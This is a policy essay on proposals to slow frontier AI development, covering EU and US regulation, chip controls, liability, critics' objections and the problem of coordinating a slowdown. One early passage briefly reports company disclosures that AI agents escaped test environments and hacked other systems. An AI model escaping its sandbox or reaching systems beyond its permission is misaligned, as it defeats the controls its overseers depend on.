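
The European Union has the broadest legal powers over the models themselves. Since August 2, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of this year's expected revenue would be about $1 billion, or 2% of what it has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so a fine would hardly slow it. Losing European customers would hurt far more, but OpenAI could keep training models in America.

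The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act applies to models on sale but exempts much of the activity that worries Amodei.

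American chip rules slow Chinese developers rather than the frontier. Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centre is abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, a developer that had been quadrupling its effective compute every year would only double it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three more chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Such rules could make an American slowdown easier, because a longer lead over China leaves more time to spend on safety.

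Local votes restrict where companies can build data centres. On November 3, by CNBC's count, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. These results can stop or delay projects there and in the other places that voted, but developers can usually build elsewhere, so the effect on total computing power is probably small so far.

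In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats. If a national moratorium froze the electricity available to AI in the United States, computing power there could grow only as operators replaced old chips with more efficient ones. Chip efficiency now improves by 40% a year, so computing power would double about every two years instead of every nine months. Companies would respond by building data centres abroad.

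### Too much, too little, or the wrong people

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, is the best-known opponent of the proposals. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he rejected both an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and a system of government approval for models. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Speaking about fears of AI, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*CBS News' It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

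Liability constrains AI developers, and Europe is strengthening it. From December 9, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so its maker can owe compensation for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Amodei fears an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and a developer that expected such an attack to bankrupt it would have no financial reason to guard against anything worse. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

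In November Sacks called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about the costs. A $20 million assessment would take 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Exempting small training runs would solve most of this problem for now, but the exemption would work less well each year, as better algorithms let small runs produce models that only large ones can produce today.

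Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to who is proposing the slowdown. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to pace it, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that starts from everyone's present position does favour the leader. This is a reason for a government to set the terms, as Amodei now also asks.

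Lifland thinks the proposals don't go far enough. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so domestic law alone wouldn't be enough.

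### Could a slowdown hold?

Companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking an agreement that benefits them all. Two developers that both wait 90 days keep their relative positions, but one that waits alone falls three months behind, which could be its whole lead. This problem remains even if, as Sacks says, companies can simply choose not to build superintelligence. A joint promise would help, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A law would bind everyone, but Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year".

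Countries face the same dilemma with more at stake. Anthropic disclosed in November that its unreleased models had discovered a way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but any intelligence agency would want such a model before its rivals had one. Theft could also make a slowdown fail. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for building an AI that automates research, and perhaps the model itself.

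Any fixed limit becomes less effective over time. If better algorithms and cheaper computing keep cutting the cost of training a given model about fourfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15 million in three years. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, a government would have to cut its limit on training compute by two-thirds annually to keep capability constant, and it would have more and more developers to monitor. A slowdown would also slow this trend, but not stop it, because finding better algorithms takes large experiments.

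The best reason to think a slowdown could work is that few companies make the chips. Nearly all AI chips come from TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. A few governments could therefore count new chips as they are made. The sites for the largest training runs are also hard to hide from satellites, because they use gigawatts of electricity. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same ones can serve customers or run experiments. Evaluators could work inside the companies to check, as some bank supervisors do inside banks, and each company would then know whether its competitors were keeping their promises.

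Relations with China aren't entirely hostile either. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is much less than a treaty that limits training, but the treaty's inspectors would need a similar channel.

Public opposition to AI could grow faster than diplomacy. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are building. Opposition can hold back a technology that is also expensive, as it did with nuclear power. The United States ended up with about a tenth of the reactors its planners had expected, without any treaty or national ban.

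The nuclear precedent has limits. American utilities lost little by giving up on reactors because they could burn coal or gas instead, while a company or an army that gave up more capable AI might have no substitute. And after American utilities stopped ordering reactors, France kept building them and eventually got most of its electricity from nuclear power.
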